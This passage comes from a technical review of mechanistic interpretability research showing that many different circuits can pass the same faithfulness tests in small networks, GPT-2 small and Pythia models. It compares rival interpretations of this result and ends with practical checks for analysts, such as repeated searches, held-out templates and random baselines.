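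They then listed the logic gates that each neuron in these circuits might represent. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 1 when both are. The neuron fits an OR gate if activations above 0.25 count as "true", and an AND gate if only those above 0.75 do. The 85 circuits averaged 536 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also started from a proposed algorithm and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They swapped such a value between two inputs and checked whether the network's answer changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried two algorithms for XOR. Both passed perfectly, with a combined total of 159 possible placements in the network, so the interventions did not identify a single explanation.

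Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

These totals probably overstate the disagreement, because two circuits can count separately even if they differ only by a harmless extra edge. A network with two true-or-false inputs also gives researchers few ways to tell explanations apart. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers were again only three neurons wide. They accept that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale needs to show why.

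### Different circuits for one task in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues looked for the same problem in GPT-2 small. They trained a mask over the model's edges to find a circuit, which they call a sheaf, that does the task with all other edges set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from the circuits already found. For IOI, this gave circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both produced the right name every time. The two circuits shared only 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, or 4.1%. On other tasks, mostly tests of grammar, the overlap was between 5% and 11%.

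Chen and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to chance, but for IOI the overlap is about twice that. Two random circuits with a and b edges, drawn from a graph of E edges, share ab/E edges on average:

1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 ≈ 46.

The actual 96 is more than seven standard deviations above this, even though the search penalised sharing.

The completeness scores also suggest that the shared edges matter. With the smaller circuit removed, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, about as often as guessing would, even though it still contained all but 96 of the larger circuit's edges. If the larger circuit were an independent second mechanism, it should have continued to work. Either it depends on the 96 shared edges, or the other remaining edges interfere with it.

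Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20, which the researchers take as evidence against a common core. But random circuits of the same size would almost never have even one edge common to all 20. A circuit of just those 11 edges chose the right name more than 90% of the time.

Three of the 11 edges were enough to reach 86.7%. They form a chain from the token embeddings to the first MLP, then to the values of head 10.7, and then to the output. The chain may work because no edge reaches the head's queries or keys, so the head should attend about equally to every position. Wang and colleagues had found that head 10.7 lowers the logits of names it attends to. It would therefore lower the logit of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", which occurs once.

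If this is right, the three edges solve the task by counting names, which is at most part of how the full model works. When Wang and colleagues made both names occur twice, GPT-2 small was still usually right, although counting alone would have left it guessing. The chain could therefore be a high-scoring circuit that misrepresents how the model works.

Chen and colleagues argue that the model can do without any one of the three edges. Removing any one from the full model left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. When they barred the search from using any of the three, it found no circuit with accuracy above 80% on the whole task. The search succeeded only after they split IOI into prompts where the answer is the first name and prompts where it is the second. Within either half, a circuit can succeed by always choosing the name in the same position, without detecting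 any repetition. The circuits that avoid the three edges may therefore be doing an easier task.

There is also a good theoretical reason to expect many faithful circuits. If the later computation is roughly linear, the output is roughly a sum of contributions from many edges. These edges have so many possible subsets that some very different ones will have almost the same sum, just as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both make 5. But edges that could produce the answer when all the others are removed may not be the ones the intact model relies on.

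Other search methods were unstable too. ACDC's circuits changed with the arbitrary order in which it tested the heads within a layer. Of the 608 edges that appeared in any of these circuits, 174 appeared in all of them. With edge pruning, which trains a mask over edges, the result depended on the training objective. When the objective rewarded only the right answer, the two least similar IOI circuits overlapped by 6%. Matching the model's whole output distribution raised this to 34%, so a stricter definition of the behaviour seems to allow fewer alternative circuits.

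### Different inputs, interchangeable circuits

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar observations. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task in which the model sees five words, then a target word and ten fillers, then the first five words again, and has to produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a mixed control. For each of these five conditions, they ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

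In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits from the same word-frequency band had an average overlap of 0.385, and two from different bands had 0.366. The difference is statistically reliable, but the search itself caused far more variation than word frequency did. An analyst who overlooked this could easily report that rare and common words use different circuits. Only 21 to 27% of a band's edges recurred in all three runs. Even so, across the five models, circuits did about as well on prompts from another run as on their own, with a ratio of 0.99 to 1.02.

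To test whether the differences between bands mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges shared by all five conditions and added those found for only one band. These additions raised accuracy on the other conditions 81 to 97% as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, including every edge found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the shared edges and the full circuits.

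They also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, selected by the first token. Under one rule the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and under the other it had to recall a memorised pairing. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on the later attention heads and recall on the later MLPs. In these models, edges specific to one rule did not help with the other, and circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules.

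This is strong evidence that word frequency doesn't switch these models between mechanisms on the copying task. It is weaker evidence that all 75 circuits carry out one computation, because transfer tests compare outputs, and two circuits can reach the same output by different steps. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that swapping the residual stream at the final token between bands swapped the answer in at least 94% of cases in the four larger models. But the swap worked best within the last three layers, where the stream probably already contains the answer, so it adds little evidence about the earlier steps.

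In Li and Subramani's experiments, circuits of whole heads and MLP blocks were consistent across inputs but not specific to a task. Circuits of neurons were task-specific but varied from input to input. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Components that recur consistently are also not necessarily important. For Boolean logic, the same components recurred across examples, but removing them did little more damage than removing random ones.

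Li and Subramani also removed the components that were in one task's circuit but not another's. For most tasks, this harmed other tasks at least as much as the task itself. Addition was the exception, since removing its components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. An edge between two of these shared blocks could be real and important yet reveal almost nothing about how the model adds or identifies a name.

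Li and Subramani often found very similar circuits for different tasks, while Chen and colleagues found very different circuits for a single task. Much of the contrast comes from the units they selected. Li and Subramani chose from between 234 and 1,188 components per model, while Chen and colleagues chose from 32,491 edges and penalised reusing them. The researchers in all four studies agree that passing the standard tests doesn't make a circuit the only explanation. However, Chen and colleagues attribute the variation to several mechanisms, while Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the search picking different edges from one computation.

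Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible causes of variation. The search may be unstable, several small subgraphs may be equally good, or the model may contain several independent pathways. They consider their results direct evidence for the first two causes, but only consistent with independent pathways. Establishing that such pathways exist would require removing several circuits separately and together.

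### Is there one true mechanism?

One view is that a trained network computes its answer in one particular way, and interpretability researchers should find out which. On this view, if incompatible circuits pass the same tests, the tests are too weak, and an edge that isn't part of the actual computation is an artefact, however high its circuit scores. Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter criteria, drawn from causal abstraction theory, for people who hold this view. An explanation would have to account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out. But the only account that leaves nothing out is the network itself, and there may be more than one good way to simplify it.

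On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it predicts what the model will do and helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues point to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different quantities but make identical predictions. They note that Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly on pragmatic grounds. A pragmatist would call an edge an artefact if relying on it led to a wrong prediction or a failed intervention. The three-edge circuit would be acceptable for predicting answers to ordinary IOI prompts, but probably not for prompts in which both names occur twice. This position is weak because an analyst rarely knows in advance which inputs and interventions will matter.

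Chen and colleagues hold that a redundant network can contain several real circuits at once, all active in normal operation. Work on Llama 2 7B cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues gives this some independent support, as it found several pathways writing the answer in parallel. On this view, an edge can be genuine even if another good circuit lacks it. The artefacts are edges that work only because the ablation has switched off everything else, and the claim that one circuit is the whole mechanism.

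This position can be tested. If heads X and Y are independent routes to the answer, removing either should leave the behaviour intact, and removing both should destroy it. The two IOI circuits don't fit this pattern, because removing just one reduced the model to guessing. So although they are good evidence that more than one circuit can be faithful to the same behaviour, they give little support to the claim that GPT-2 small has two separate mechanisms for IOI.

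For a single long-range edge, these positions often differ little in practice. If cutting the edge in the intact model changes nothing, either alone or together with its plausible substitutes, none of the positions gives much reason to keep it in an explanation of the behaviour.

### Practical checks

An analyst can start by drawing new prompts of the same kind and repeating the entire search. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, keeping only the edges found in most of them. ACDC kept about 2.8% of the 80,581 edges in Pythia-1.4b, so if each run picked edges at random, only about two would appear in all three. Edges that recur are therefore unlikely to be random noise, but they can still be false, because a search with a systematic bias will make the same mistake each time. It also helps to vary arbitrary settings,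 such as the order in which ACDC tests heads, and to compare methods that work differently.

New prompts from an old template may not expose a shortcut, so the analyst should also hold back whole templates. For IOI, the test set needs both name orders, unfamiliar names and some prompts on which counting gives the wrong answer. A circuit that changes with the template isn't necessarily wrong. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed the ten filler words from their copying task, the new circuits had an overlap of only 0.54 with the old ones, but edges found for one version helped almost as much with the other. Running each circuit on the other template's prompts is more informative than comparing the circuits' edges.

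The overlap between circuits should be compared with the overlap between random circuits of equal size. In the task with two rules, circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, but circuits of those sizes would have an overlap of 0.14 by chance, so the result is weaker evidence of shared mechanisms than it might seem. The random circuits should also contain the same mix of component types. EAP-IG selected mostly MLP blocks in the Gemma 2 models, which alone would make circuits for unrelated tasks look similar.

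The analyst can check specificity by cutting the edge and measuring the damage to several unrelated tasks. For the edge from 7.9 to 9.9, these could be IOI, list completion and simple arithmetic. Damage to list completion would fit a general mechanism for skipping items already mentioned. Similar damage to all three would suggest that the edge does something very general or that the intervention disrupts the model. Cutting matched random edges would help distinguish between these two explanations.

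Finally, the analyst should write down a prediction before intervening, including the expected direction and rough size of the effect and the result that would count against the edge. Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly decided in advance what would count as detecting the two rules. Predictions are most useful when they differ between rival circuits. Suppose one circuit has an edge from layer 3 to the queries of a head in layer 9, and an equally faithful one doesn't. Cutting the edge will shift the later head's attention if the first circuit is right, but not if the second is. The analyst can test this by cutting the edge in the otherwise intact model, on prompts that weren't used to find either circuit.
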